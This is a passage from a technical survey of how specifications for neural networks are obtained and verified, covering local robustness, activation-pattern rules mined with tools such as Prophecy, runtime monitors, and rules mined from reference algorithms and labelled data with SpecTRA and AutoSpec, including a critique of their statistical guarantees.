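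Local robustness starts from one example with a known label, and requires the network to give the same label to everything sufficiently similar. A classifier usually calculates a score for each label and chooses the highest. If the example x has label i, the requirement is

score_i(x′) − score_j(x′) > 0

for every other label j and every input x′ within a distance ε of x. For images, the distance is usually the largest change to any single pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, every pixel may change at the same time, but none by more than 0.05.

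This specifies what the network should do, based on a person's label and the assumption that such small changes don't alter what the picture shows. The question is how much of the task it covers.

Geng and colleagues examined this in 2022 using MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Suppose a verifier proved local robustness around every training image, with ε at 0.05, the largest value in the 2021 competition. The proofs would cover none of the test images, because any two images of the same digit differ by well over 0.05 in at least one pixel. For example, if one person's 1 is slightly further to the left than another's, some pixels will be nearly black in one image and nearly white in the other.

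A larger ε doesn't solve the problem, because the property soon becomes false. In one example, changing the pixels of a training image of a 1 by at most 0.2 made the network classify it as an 8.

Local robustness can still rule out deliberate manipulation of a known image, but as a definition of a digit it amounts to a list of memorized examples. The 2024 paper by Geng and colleagues calls it an extremely overfitted way to learn a specification. Coverage is better for networks with fewer inputs but can still be low. In one type of ACAS Xu encounter, neighbourhoods around three reference points covered 4.2% of the region where the advice is "weak left". Both papers propose activation patterns as specifications instead, since inputs of the same class often share a pattern even when their pixels differ widely.

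### Other sources of intent

Labels are the most widely available record of what people wanted, but each one covers a single example and some are wrong. The MNIST test set, for instance, contains an image labelled 7 that a person could easily take for a 1. If a network has replaced an older, trusted algorithm, people can also check the network against it.

Specifications also come from rules that experts write for the application. One set of competition tasks concerns networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft part. The rules include "if-then" conditions, which require the estimate to fall in a certain range when the sensor readings are within given ranges. Another set concerns networks that plan the operation of a power grid, where the flow through each line must stay within that line's limits.

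Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, list the kinds of property that Seshia and colleagues identified in a 2018 survey. Besides robustness, they include:

- monotonicity, for example that raising a certain input never lowers the output
- fairness, for example that changing only a person's sex never changes a decision
- semantic invariance, where a change that preserves the meaning of an input should not affect the result
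- other relations between inputs and outputs
- assumptions about which inputs can occur
- temporal properties, which concern behaviour over time
- system-level properties, which concern the whole car or aircraft and not just the network
- coverage criteria, which concern how thoroughly tests exercise the network

Some of these properties can be stated without defining the classes, but they leave most of the task unspecified. A network that returned the same output for every input would satisfy both the monotonicity example and the fairness example.

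Xie and colleagues propose another way to express a concept that nobody can define, which is to use a second network. Their example is a car that must slow down when a stop sign appears. They call the second network a specification network, and here its only job is to recognize stop signs. If g is this network and f is the one that controls the car, the property is:

if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate"

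A verifier can check this for all images x, because both sides are now conditions on the outputs of networks. A second network could also recognize realistic inputs. This would help with properties that cover every possible input, because the counterexamples that verifiers find for such properties are often images that no camera would produce.

The proof still depends on g's accuracy. If g misses snow-covered stop signs, the property does not require the car to stop for them. If f misses them too, the verifier may accept the property even though the car drives past the signs. To avoid shared errors, Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data from f's, preferably with a different architecture. They suggest that developers could train specification networks themselves, take them from public collections, or get them from regulators and testing bodies. A regulator's network would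 give different manufacturers the same standard, but someone would still have to judge whether it recognizes stop signs correctly.

### Writing the property down

Verifiers need these properties written in a common language. The competition uses VNN-LIB, whose first version assumed one network with one input and one output, each a block of numbers. To check a property that involved two networks, people had to merge the networks into a single file, so they verified a different file from the one they deployed.

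*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version of VNN-LIB that accepts several networks, or several copies of the same one. To check monotonicity, for example, a user can declare two copies and ask for a pair of inputs where the second input is larger but the second output is smaller. If the verifier proves that no such pair exists, the network is monotonic. A user can also declare a specification network next to the network under test. The new version can refer to neurons in hidden layers, so a user can make an activation pattern the precondition of a property.

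VNN-LIB 2.0 requires the user to state which type of number the network uses. Many verifiers calculate with exact real numbers, while a deployed network rounds after each step. A property may therefore hold in the exact calculation but fail in the deployed network. VNN-LIB 2.0 still allows proofs that assume exact arithmetic, but only if the user explicitly accepts this risk. Rounding also affects counterexamples. Kaulen and colleagues found some that violated a property on one machine but not on another.

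Even a property written in a precise language may not describe the complete system. Alberti and colleagues point out that software often rescales an image before passing it to the network, and that the network file usually doesn't include this step. If the software multiplies every pixel by 2, a proof that allows changes of 0.05 at the network's input covers changes of only 0.025 in the original image.

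## Mining rules over neuron activations

Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB lets a user make an activation pattern the precondition of a property, but someone still has to find a useful pattern. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues mined such patterns automatically in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). Their rules have the form "if these neurons are on and those are off, the network gives this answer".

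### Input rules and layer rules

Their running example takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and has two layers of two neurons each. With a letter for each neuron, it computes:

```
p = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
q = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
r = ReLU(0.5p − 0.2q)
s = ReLU(0.1q − 0.5p)
score for class 1 = r − s
score for class 2 = s − r
```

The network's answer is the class with the higher score. Suppose p is on and q is off. Then x₁ − x₂ is positive and x₁ + x₂ is at most 0. Since q contributes nothing to the next layer, r is on with the value 0.5(x₁ − x₂), and s is off because its sum is negative. This makes the score for class 1 positive and the score for class 2 negative, so the rule "if p is on and q is off, the answer is class 1" is true for every input.

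This is an input rule, meaning it fixes the state of every neuron that feeds into the neurons it mentions. As in Bollig's networks, this makes each neuron's sum linear, so each "on" or "off" becomes one linear inequality in the inputs. Together the inequalities describe a convex region, which contains the line segment between any two of its points. Here the region is a wedge covering a quarter of the plane.

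To find such a rule, Gopinath and colleagues start with the complete pattern of one input. For (1, −1), p and r are on and q and s are off. They then use a verifier, Reluplex, to check whether the rule still holds without the conditions on the last layer, then without those on the layer before, and so on until it fails. They restore the layer that caused the failure and try to drop its neurons one at a time. In the example, the conditions on r and s are unnecessary, but those on p and q are needed. Without the condition on q, the rule would cover (4, 3), which the network puts in class 2. Without the condition on p, it would cover (−1, 0), where both scores are 0.

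Input rules are easy to read when a network has few inputs, but they often have very little support. Gopinath and colleagues list 22 input rules for an MNIST network with ten layers of ten neurons. Half of these rules match fewer than 20 of the 60,000 training images, and two match only one.

A layer rule constrains neurons in one layer but not in earlier layers. For example, "If r is on and s is off, the answer is class 1" covers everything the input rule covers, as well as inputs such as (1, 0), where p and q are both on. It covers about 44% of the plane. On the MNIST network, all eight layer rules matched more than 3,000 training images.

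The larger support makes layer rules harder to interpret, because each rule covers a union of convex regions, one for each possible pattern of the earlier neurons. Gopinath and colleagues warn that rules too close to the output are uninteresting because they only restate the answer. The layer rule in the two-input network is an example, since r is on exactly when the answer is class 1.

### Learning rules from recorded activations

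The search for input rules calls the verifier at every step. For layer rules, Gopinath and colleagues used a cheaper method that learns from data, and Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, turned it into a tool of that name. The 2019 paper illustrates the method with five inputs to the small network:

| Input | p | q | Class 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | on | off | yes |
| (1, 0) | on | on | yes |
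| (0, 1) | off | on | no |
| (4, 3) | on | on | no |
| (1, −1) | on | off | yes |

Prophecy runs the network on a dataset and records the activations in a chosen layer. It then trains a decision tree to predict the network's answer from them. In the example, the tree first tests whether p is on and, if so, whether q is on. Each path through the tree is a candidate rule, and Prophecy keeps only the pure paths, whose training inputs all have the same outcome. The path "p on, q off" is pure, so it becomes a rule. Prophecy rejects the path "p on, q on" because it contains both (1, 0) and (4, 3), which have different outcomes.

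Prophecy then measures how well the rules work on new data. If the user asks for a proof, it passes the rule with the most support to Marabou, a verifier.

Until then, a pure path is only a likely invariant, like those Daikon reports. If the tree had split on q first, it would have stopped at "q off", which is also pure for these five inputs. But that rule is false, because the input (−1, 0) leaves q off and gets a tie.

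The current version of Prophecy can also use thresholds on a neuron's value instead of just "on" and "off". The 2025 paper gives three rules for an MNIST network that ends in a layer of 32 neurons followed by a layer of 10:

| Outcome | Layer | Conditions | Training images matched | Precision on new images | Recall on new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified as 2 | 32 neurons | 15, on or off | 917 | 94.7% | 18.4% |
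| Correctly classified as 5 | 10 neurons | 12, on values | 4,332 | 100% | 78.2% |
| Misclassified | 32 neurons | 7, on values | 54 | 80% | 30% |

Here, a rule's precision is the share of images matching it that have the stated outcome, and its recall is the share of images with that outcome that match it. Precision is always 100% on the training images because Prophecy discards every path with lower precision.

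The rule for 5 has the best figures but is probably the least informative. The layer it describes has one neuron for each digit and seems to hold the network's final scores, so the rule mostly requires a high score for 5 and limits the scores for the other digits.

### What a proof covers

Marabou proved the rule for 5 in 15 seconds. For the rule about 2, it ruled out the answers 4 to 9 but ran out of time on 0, 1 and 3. The whole attempt took 20 minutes.

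Even a successful proof covers only some of the inputs that satisfy the rule. Prophecy takes the training images that match the rule and finds the lowest and highest value of each pixel and of each neuron in the layer. Marabou then checks only inputs whose pixel and neuron values all fall within these ranges. The proof therefore doesn't cover an image that satisfies the rule but has, for example, one pixel brighter than in any of the matching training images.

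If Marabou finds a counterexample or runs out of time, Prophecy tries the remaining labels again on a smaller region. It first fixes the neurons in the layer at the values they have for one matching training image. If that fails, it also fixes every pixel at that image's values. This leaves a single input, which the network is already known to classify correctly, so the check must succeed.

Prophecy can therefore always end with a proof, but in the extreme case the proof shows only that the network classifies one training image correctly, which running the network once would also show. To know what "proved" means, a user has to find out which region the proof covered for each label.

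When a proof failed, the 2019 method made the rule stricter by adding conditions on more neurons in the same layer. If the proof still failed with every neuron in the layer fixed, Gopinath and colleagues discarded the rule. A successful proof holds for all inputs that satisfy the final rule, though that rule may match far fewer inputs than the original.

Rules that look reliable in the data often fail this kind of check. *Cubing for Tuning* (2025), which presents a way to speed up automatic solvers, used 235 test problems about whether an activation pattern guarantees a certain answer. It found that almost none of the patterns guaranteed the answer, although earlier work had reported a correlation.

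The checks are also hard in principle. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) examines the problems of deciding whether a set of rules is true of a network, whether the rules contradict each other, and whether they determine the output for every input. Most versions of these problems are co-NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every instance quickly.

### Splitting proofs about ACAS Xu

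A layer rule can also help prove a property that someone has already written. Suppose the property requires one of the ACAS Xu networks to advise "clear of conflict", meaning that no turn is needed, for all inputs in some region. A verifier can first prove that every input in the region produces a certain pattern in a middle layer, and then that this pattern always leads to that advice, so each proof involves only part of the network.

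Gopinath and colleagues tried this on one of the 45 networks, using 384,221 inputs with known advice. For all three properties they tested, the most useful pattern was in the fifth of the network's six layers. It matched 109,417 inputs, more than a quarter of them, but Reluplex could not prove it as mined. For the first property, the proof succeeded only after they constrained 48 of the layer's 50 neurons.

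| Property | Direct proof | Proof using the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 2 | unfinished after 12 hours | about 3 hours 10 minutes |
| 3 | about 5 hours | about 1 hour 36 minutes |

The pattern covered only 5,276 of the 7,618 known inputs in the region for property 2, and 256 of 441 for property 3. Gopinath and colleagues therefore divided the region into many pieces and checked them in parallel. The times in the table include only the longest of the final parallel checks, so the total computation was larger.

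They also translated some rules into statements about the aircraft. For example, at one combination of distance and angles, the advice was "clear of conflict" whatever the speeds of the two aircraft. Experts on the system confirmed that this property was valid, and it was new to them.

### One pattern for a whole class

A decision tree can produce hundreds of rules for the same answer. For the advice "clear of conflict", the fifth layer alone yielded 834 rules. Geng and colleagues (2022) instead look for a single pattern per class, using neurons from every layer.

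The method finds the pattern for the digit 1 by running the network on all training images labelled 1 and counting how often each neuron is on. With a threshold of 0.99, the pattern requires a neuron to be on if it was on for at least 99% of these images, and off if it was on for at most 1%. All other neurons are unconstrained.

Marabou proved that the network classifies every possible image matching the pattern for 1 as a 1. The proof covers matching images at any distance from a known image, whereas a local robustness proof covers only images within a fixed distance. The pattern matches 959 (84%) of the 1,135 ones in the test set, while the neighbourhoods around training images contain none of them.

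The 84% applies only to the digit 1, which is also the only digit for which the paper reports a proof without a distance limit. Over all ten digits, the patterns match 78% of the test images. The threshold makes a large difference:

| Threshold | Test images that match their own digit's pattern, of 10,000 | Matches with another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
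| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

A lower threshold makes the patterns stricter, because more neurons meet it and become conditions. At 1.00, the patterns match nearly every image of the right digit, but they are so loose that Geng and colleagues could construct, for any two digits, an input that followed the patterns of both. At 0.99, they proved that no input can follow the patterns of two digits at once.

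Only 775 of the 980 zeros in the test set match the pattern for 0, despite the 99% threshold, because the threshold applies to each neuron separately while an image must satisfy all the conditions at once. According to the 2024 paper by Geng and colleagues, this pattern constrains 751 of the network's 1,024 neurons. Each of these may be in the wrong state for up to 1% of the training zeros, and those images can differ from neuron to neuron.

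If the failures were independent, 23 neurons that each failed for 1% of images would be enough to lower the share that match to 0.99²³, or about 79%, the observed share. If all 751 failed that often, only 0.05% of the zeros would match. The observed share is much higher, presumably because most of the neurons fail less often and the same unusual images cause many of the failures.

The 2022 paper defines a 0.99 pattern as one that at least 99% of the class's training images follow. Its counting method, which Geng and colleagues describe as approximate, doesn't ensure this.

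They also combined patterns with local robustness. They took seven images from the 2021 verification competition that an MNIST network can misclassify after small changes, and considered only changed images that still followed the correct digit's 0.99 pattern. For six of the seven, Marabou proved that no such image would be misclassified, even if every pixel changed by up to 0.3, six times the largest change in the competition.

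### Removing conditions that the proof does not need

Some conditions in a pattern are unnecessary. In the two-input network, "r is on and s is off" guarantees class 1, but r and s can never both be on, so "r is on" is enough. Fewer conditions can only increase the number of matching inputs. The 2024 paper compares three ways to find a minimal pattern, from which no condition can be removed without losing the proof:

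- Coarsen removes one condition at a time and asks Marabou to prove the rule again. If the proof fails, it restores the condition. This takes one call to the verifier for each condition.
- StochCoarsen removes a random group of conditions. If the proof succeeds, it continues with those that remain, and if not, it tries another group.
- OptAdvPrune uses adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that the network misclassifies them. A rule that has been proved must exclude them all, so each one violates at least one of its conditions. The method keeps every condition that an adversarial example violates, drops the others, and only then calls the verifier. It usually keeps too many, because one example may violate several conditions when any one of them would be enough to exclude it.

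These are the results for the digit 0 on the same MNIST network:

| Method | Conditions | Verifier calls | Test images of 0 that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 0.99 pattern | 751 | 1 | 71.5% |
| Coarsen | 480 | 751 | 98.8% |
| StochCoarsen | 532 | 33 | 93.0% |
| OptAdvPrune | 618 | 15 | 81.3% |

StochCoarsen achieves most of the improvement with less than 5% of the calls. With a limit of five minutes per call, Coarsen could take up to 63 hours for this one digit. If a call times out, the condition stays, so the result may include conditions that Marabou could have proved unnecessary with more time.

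The improvement may be somewhat smaller than the table suggests. The 2022 paper reported 79% for the original pattern with the same network and threshold, compared with 71.5% here. Geng and colleagues also accept a proof that covers only matching images near a reference image, and their results don't show which patterns have only this limited proof.

Patterns helped on ACAS Xu as well. In the encounter where neighbourhoods around three reference points covered 4.2% of the "weak left" region, a pattern mined from the same three points covered 10.6%. A pattern mined from the entire region covered 26.4%, and removing unnecessary conditions raised this to 32.4%.

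Coarsen can test conditions one at a time because removing more of them never makes a failed proof succeed. Testing one at a time doesn't work for circuits, the parts of a network that researchers believe produce a certain behaviour. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example in which removing any one of three components changes a circuit's output, but removing a particular pair of them does not, because their effects cancel out.

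Hadad and colleagues use a verifier to prove that a circuit's output stays close to the full network's output for every input in a continuous region. When a circuit is found by testing only sample inputs, tiny changes to the input could break this agreement.

### Whether the network's answer is right

Using these rules as specifications is circular. A proof that "if p is on and q is off, the answer is class 1" shows what the network will answer, but not that class 1 is correct. If a network always mistook snow-covered stop signs for speed limit signs, a miner might find the activation pattern behind this mistake, and a verifier might prove that the pattern always leads to "speed limit". The rule would then describe the mistake as if it were intended behavior, like a postcondition that a language model had copied from faulty code.

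Geng and colleagues can reply that their patterns depend on more than the network's answers. They mine the pattern for 1 from images that people labelled as 1, then compare it with the labels of test images not used in the mining. At the 0.99 threshold, only 24 of 7,839 matches were between an image and the pattern for a digit other than its label. When the pattern and the label differ, the label may be wrong, as with the test image labelled 7 that looks like a 1.

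The labels are evidence that the answers are right, but only for images like those in the dataset. The proof establishes what the network will answer for every image that follows the pattern, without showing whether that answer is right. If the network misclassifies a snow-covered stop sign and none of the labelled images shows one, neither the labels nor the proof will reveal the mistake. The proof may also cover images that don't look like any digit, for which no answer is right.

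Prophecy can use labels too, by mining separate rules for correct and incorrect answers, but an attempt to prove such a rule ran into the same problem. The network predicted how much noise an airfoil makes, and Prophecy mined conditions under which the prediction was within 0.192 of the true value. Proving this for every matching input would have required the true value for inputs that nobody had measured.

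Gopinath and colleagues therefore used a weaker property. They took the range from the lowest to the highest output for the matching training inputs, extended it by 0.192 at each end, and used Marabou to try to prove that the prediction stays inside it. A prediction can satisfy this condition and still be far from the true value.

The objection doesn't apply to the ACAS Xu proofs, because the required advice came from outside the mining. The mined pattern was only a step in the proof, so it didn't need to describe intended behavior.

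### Activation rules as monitors

Activation rules can also serve as monitors, which check each input while the network is in use and raise an alarm if its activations look abnormal. Monitoring doesn't require a proof, so it is possible even for networks too large to verify.

Geng and colleagues (2024) tested patterns this way on VGG-19, a large image classifier. They used two standard attacks to generate 100 adversarial examples for each image they selected, and the patterns rejected all of them. However, each pattern matched only about 40% of its own class's training images, and they selected only images that matched. A monitor that rejected every input that didn't match would also reject about 60% of ordinary images. An attacker who knew about the monitor could look for adversarial examples that match the pattern, though this is harder than fooling the network alone.

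*AdvScan* (2026) reports a clear difference between the activations for ordinary and adversarial images in a network small enough for a cheap embedded device. For ordinary images of class 0, neuron 0 in one layer was strongly active and neuron 6 was not. Adversarial images of class 0 that made the network answer 6 showed the reverse. But a monitor without access to the true class would have to distinguish these images from ordinary images of class 6, and the experiment compared them only with ordinary images of class 0. The *AdvScan* detector itself measures the device's power consumption, which changed along with the activations.

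Small devices may lack the capacity to check hundreds of neurons for every input. *TERMon* (2026), a monitor built into hardware, uses only eight numbers. Two describe the input, and three describe the output, including the network's confidence in its answer. The other three summarize activations: the average in an early layer, the share of that layer's neurons that are off, and the largest value in a later layer.

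Gopinath and colleagues describe AntidoteRT, a tool for defending poisoned networks. An attacker poisons a network by adding examples with a hidden trigger, such as a small mark, to its training data, so that the trigger later causes a wrong answer. AntidoteRT uses Prophecy to mine patterns from clean and poisoned inputs, then flags new inputs that match the poisoned patterns and estimates their correct labels. It needs samples of poisoned inputs, so someone must already have found or guessed the trigger.

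A 2021 study by Anna Lukina and others, cited by Geng and colleagues, used activation patterns to detect inputs from classes the network had not seen in training.

Prophecy's own monitor predicts whether the network's answer is correct. It counts how many rules for correct answers and how many for incorrect answers an input matches across several layers, predicts whichever has more matches, and reports "uncertain" if there is a tie. *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment (A Comparative and Replicability Study)* (2024) compared it with two other monitors and found that only Prophecy could handle both images and tables of data without modification. The 2025 version uses the decision trees directly instead of searching a list of rules, which reduced the running time by about 70% on image networks.

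In the 2025 paper, Gopinath and colleagues also tried this kind of rule on CLIP, a much larger model that matches images with captions. CLIP chose the right caption for 98% of 5,173 photographs of cars and trucks. They selected 400 images it had classified correctly and 97 it had misclassified, and recorded 263,168 activation values for each image. The rules they mined were perfect on the training images. On the test images, precision was 67% for the rule for correct answers and 36% for the rule for incorrect answers.

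These figures are worse than they look. The published percentages imply that the test set contained 100 correctly classified images and 49 misclassified ones, which matched the rules as follows:

| Rule | Correctly classified images that matched | Misclassified images that matched |
|---|---|---|
| "The answer is correct" | 69 of 100 | 34 of 49 |
| "The answer is incorrect" | 7 of 100 | 4 of 49 |

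Each rule matched almost the same share of both groups. An image that matched the rule for correct answers was therefore no more likely to get a correct answer than a test image chosen at random, which had a 67% chance. These results give no sign that the rules can detect errors, although Gopinath and colleagues write that the rules show potential. With about 350 training images and more than 263,000 values for each, a decision tree can easily find thresholds that separate the two groups by coincidence.

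Gopinath and colleagues then mined separate rules for cars and trucks. The rules for correctly classified images had 59% precision for each vehicle, compared with the roughly one third of the test set that each made up. But some of that precision may come from distinguishing cars from trucks, and the rules for misclassified images still caught only 4 of the 49 errors.

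## Mining rules about inputs and outputs

Activation patterns describe what one network does. A miner can instead look for rules that relate inputs to required outputs, taking those outputs from a source outside the network, such as an older algorithm or human labels. These rules can contradict the network and so expose mistakes. They also apply to any network that does the same task, and people who know the task can read them.

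### Rules from older algorithms

In some computer systems, a neural network has replaced a hand-written program that engineers had trusted for years. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues, 2024) calls the older program a reference algorithm. The paper's tool, SpecTRA, turns records of what reference algorithms did into rules for the network.

One of their applications is video streaming. A streaming service cuts a video into chunks, here four seconds long, and offers each chunk at several bitrates. A higher bitrate gives a better picture but takes longer to download. The viewer's device stores downloaded chunks in a buffer, and the video stops if the buffer empties. Before each download, an algorithm chooses one of six bitrates, from 300 to 4,300 kilobits per second (kbps). A network called Pensieve can make this choice. The two reference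 algorithms are a buffer-based one, which relies mainly on how full the buffer is, and a predictive one, which plans several chunks ahead.

SpecTRA doesn't need the code of the reference algorithms. It divides the range of each input into 100 equal parts to cut the input space into small cells, and keeps the cells with enough records from both algorithms. For each cell, it lists every bitrate that either algorithm chose there. A cell can contribute to a rule if both algorithms avoided at least one of the six bitrates. SpecTRA then groups nearby cells with compatible lists and draws the smallest box around each group. The rule requires the network to choose one of the bitrates recorded for the group whenever the input is in the box.

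This took less than 30 seconds and produced 30 rules. One of them applies when the buffer holds 4 to 5 seconds of video, the last two chunks each took 2.8 to 6.6 seconds to download, and the chunk before those took 5.4 to 9.2 seconds. It allows only bitrates of 300 and 750 kbps. This makes sense, because if the buffer holds 4.5 seconds and the next chunk takes 6 seconds to download, the video stops for 1.5 seconds. A lower bitrate makes the chunk smaller, so it downloads faster.

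Most of the rules are much weaker than this one, which is the only one that narrows the choice to two bitrates. Nine of the 30 exclude just one bitrate. All 30 allow 750 kbps, so a network that always chose it would satisfy them all. One rule allows 300, 750 and 1,850 kbps but not 1,200. This probably reflects a gap in the records, since there is no obvious reason to forbid a bitrate between two acceptable ones.

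The other application is congestion control, which means deciding how fast to send data over a shared network. Aurora, the neural network for this job, outputs a change in the sending rate. Earlier researchers had found that it sometimes cut the rate to the minimum in excellent conditions. SpecTRA considered only whether the rate went up, went down or stayed the same. The only rule it produced from the records of two reference algorithms, BBR and Cubic, was that for a wide range of inputs the rate must not stay exactly the same.

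Chaudhary and colleagues evaluated the rules with support and confidence, as Texada does. Support is the share of records that fall inside at least one box, and confidence is the share of those that obey every rule that applies to them. They also evaluated rules that experts had written by hand. These are the results on records that SpecTRA had not used:

| Records from | Support, mined | Confidence, mined | Support, handwritten | Confidence, handwritten |
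|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer-based algorithm | 96% | 100% | 1% | 99% |
| Predictive algorithm | 59% | 87% | 7% | 84% |
| Pensieve, three sizes | 13–26% | 97–99% | 13–25% | 85–92% |
| BBR | 74% | 81% | 1% | 38% |
| Cubic | 79% | 79% | 7% | 42% |
| Aurora, three versions | 96–100% | 100% | 1–34% | 1–100% |

The mined rules cover far more of the reference algorithms' behaviour than the experts' rules do, because the experts wrote rules only for extreme situations. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to the experts, because their rules described longer sequences of decisions and Chaudhary and colleagues had to convert them into rules about single steps.

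Aurora's perfect confidence means little because its output is a real number, which is almost never exactly zero, so it satisfies the rule trivially. BBR and Cubic, the source of the rule, violate it about a fifth of the time. The rule also doesn't distinguish good networks from bad ones. In tests with simulated connections, two retrained versions of Aurora always satisfied the rule, though one earned a reward of 3,279 and the other only 1,380.

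### When a network should break a rule

Chaudhary and colleagues also gave the rules to the verifier α,β-CROWN, with a limit of ten minutes for each:

| Network | Proved | Counterexample found | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve, small | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| Pensieve, medium | 2 | 22 | 6 |
| Pensieve, large | 1 | 28 | 1 |

The single rule for Aurora ran out of time on all three versions.

The large Pensieve network obeyed the 30 rules in 98% of the test records they covered, but the verifier found violations of 28 rules. The verifier can find violations that don't appear in the records because it searches the whole box, including situations that never arose in the tests. It could also set inputs that the rules don't mention to any value within their recorded ranges. A counterexample may therefore combine slow downloads with a high measured connection speed, which is unlikely in practice.

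Two violations show why a person still has to judge each one. In the first, the buffer held a single chunk and the last download had been slow, but Pensieve chose the highest bitrate, 4,300 kbps. The buffer-based algorithm would have chosen 300 kbps. Pensieve's chunk was about 14 times as large, so the video would probably have stopped. In the second, the buffer was well filled and only the last download had been slow, but Pensieve chose the lowest bitrate. The buffer-based algorithm would have chosen 1,850 kbps. Pensieve's choice gives a worse picture for a few seconds, but it could be the better one if the connection is about to fail.

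Engineers replace a reference algorithm with a network because the network performs better on average, which it can only do by sometimes choosing differently. A rule that forbade every difference would remove that benefit. Chaudhary and colleagues accept this and describe their rules as guidance. An engineer could use violations of a rule to find situations to simulate, then run the network's choice and the reference algorithm's from the same starting point under many possible connection speeds. Viewers care about picture quality, interruptions and changes in bitrate, so the engineer would treat a violation as a mistake only if the network's choice gave worse results on these measures.

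SpecTRA relies on a version of the common-behaviour assumption, which has a better basis here than in a single network. Different people designed the two reference algorithms on different principles, so a choice that both avoid is more likely to be bad. The two algorithms can still share a weakness. Adding a third would reduce this risk, but Chaudhary and colleagues expect it would also leave fewer cells in which all the algorithms avoid the same output.

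### Rules from labelled data

Many tasks have no trusted older algorithm to supply the required outputs. *AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) takes them from labelled data instead. Like Prophecy, it trains a decision tree, but on the inputs rather than neuron activations. The tests along each path limit the inputs to a box, which AutoSpec turns into a rule. For inputs in the box, the rule requires the most common class among the examples there or, if the labels are numbers, a value within one standard deviation of their average label. AutoSpec discards a rule if this range is wider than 20% of the full range of outputs.

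Jin and colleagues compared the tree with two simpler ways of making boxes. The grid method cuts the range of each input into ten equal parts. The clustering method groups similar inputs and ignores their labels. They used four datasets: points on a toy spiral, mobile network upload speeds (each predicted from the previous four), attacks on computer networks, and radio signals from which a model must identify the transmitting beam.

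Precision here is the share of covered test examples whose label agrees with the rules, and recall measures how few examples the rules leave uncovered:

| Dataset | Number of inputs | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy spiral | 2 | AutoSpec | 99.3% | 100% | 99.6% |
| | | Grid | 94.9% | 98.8% | 96.9% |
| | | Clustering | 93.9% | 87.1% | 90.4% |
| Upload speed | 4 | AutoSpec | 71.9% | 100% | 83.6% |
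| | | Grid | 77.6% | 99.5% | 87.2% |
| | | Clustering | 69.6% | 99.8% | 82.1% |
| | | Written by people | 89.6% | 38.9% | 54.2% |
| Network attacks | 78 | AutoSpec | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | | Clustering | 89.0% | 99.0% | 93.7% |
| Radio beams | 4,096 | AutoSpec | 43.2% | 100% | 60.4% |
| | | Clustering | 38.1% | 10.7% | 16.7% |

(AutoSpec's precision on network attacks was 99.96%. The grid method could not finish the last two datasets in six hours, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs.)

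Jin and colleagues report that AutoSpec's F1 score is on average 68% higher than the next best method's. Nearly all of this gain comes from the radio beams, where clustering did very badly. On the other datasets, AutoSpec beat the best simpler method by 3% and 7%, and on upload speed the grid did better.

F1 also overstates how good the tree's rules are. A decision tree assigns every input to some box, so its recall is close to 100% even if its rules are wrong. Precision matters more for finding mistakes in a network. The labels are the right answers, so a perfect network would match them all and still break AutoSpec's rules on 28% of the upload-speed examples and 57% of the radio examples. The rules written by people covered less than half as many examples, but a perfect network would break them on only 10% of the examples they covered.

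A more basic difficulty is that AutoSpec's rules together form a decision tree that does the same job as the network. If the tree is right 99.96% of the time, as it is on network attacks, there may be little need for a network. A network may be worthwhile when the task is too hard for a tree, as with the radio beams, but then the tree is a poor standard for judging the network.

The rules can still help someone find a mistake. Jin and colleagues trained a small network to predict upload speed and used a verifier to look for violations of the rules. In one counterexample, the four previous speeds had risen steadily, but the network predicted a sharp fall. A person can see that this prediction is suspicious without trusting the rule.

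### What AutoSpec's guarantee covers

AutoSpec attaches a statistical guarantee to each rule. It uses an inequality that Hoeffding published in 1963, which limits how far an average over a sample is likely to be from the true average. For N independent examples, each of which is either an error or not,

P(true error rate − observed error rate ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2Nε²)

To be 95% confident, we set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for ε, which gives ε = √(ln 20 / 2N). With N = 50,000, ε is about 0.00547, or 0.547 percentage points. So if a rule is 97% accurate on the sample, we can be 95% confident that its true accuracy is at least 96.45%.

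The problem is how AutoSpec measures accuracy. It counts an error only when an example falls inside the rule's box and has the wrong output, but it divides by all N examples, including those outside the box. Suppose a rule covers 1% of the examples and is wrong about every one of them. Its error rate is 1%, so its accuracy is 99%, and the guaranteed lower bound on its true accuracy is 98.45%. That bound is correct, but it is almost no help in deciding whether to trust the rule.

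A user wants to know how often the rule is right when it applies. We can use the same inequality for this, but N must then be the number of examples inside the box. With 50,000 examples in total, the margins are:

| Share of examples in the box | Examples in the box | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50,000 | 0.5 points |
| 10% | 5,000 | 1.7 points |
| 1% | 500 | 5.5 points |
| 0.1% | 50 | 17.3 points |

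A rule that covers 1% of the examples and is correct on 90% of those is therefore correct at least 84.5% of the time. This guarantee is useful, but its margin of 5.5 percentage points is ten times as wide as the one AutoSpec reports.

Even this calculation assumes that the rule was fixed before anyone saw the data. AutoSpec builds the tree to separate out boxes in which the labels agree, then calculates the guarantee from the same examples. If the labels were coin tosses and we sorted 50,000 examples by one input, we could expect about 49 runs of ten or more identical labels. If a box contained just ten examples from such a run, its rule would be right on all ten. With N = 10, the margin is 38.7 points, so the rule would appear to be right at least 61.3% of the time, although the true figure is 50%.

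Fresh examples would solve this problem, and Jin and colleagues already set some aside for evaluation. When we test many rules, the margin must grow, because a few rules will look good by luck. To be 95% confident about 1,000 rules at once, each with 500 fresh examples in its box, we replace ln 20 with ln 20,000, which gives a margin of about 10 points.

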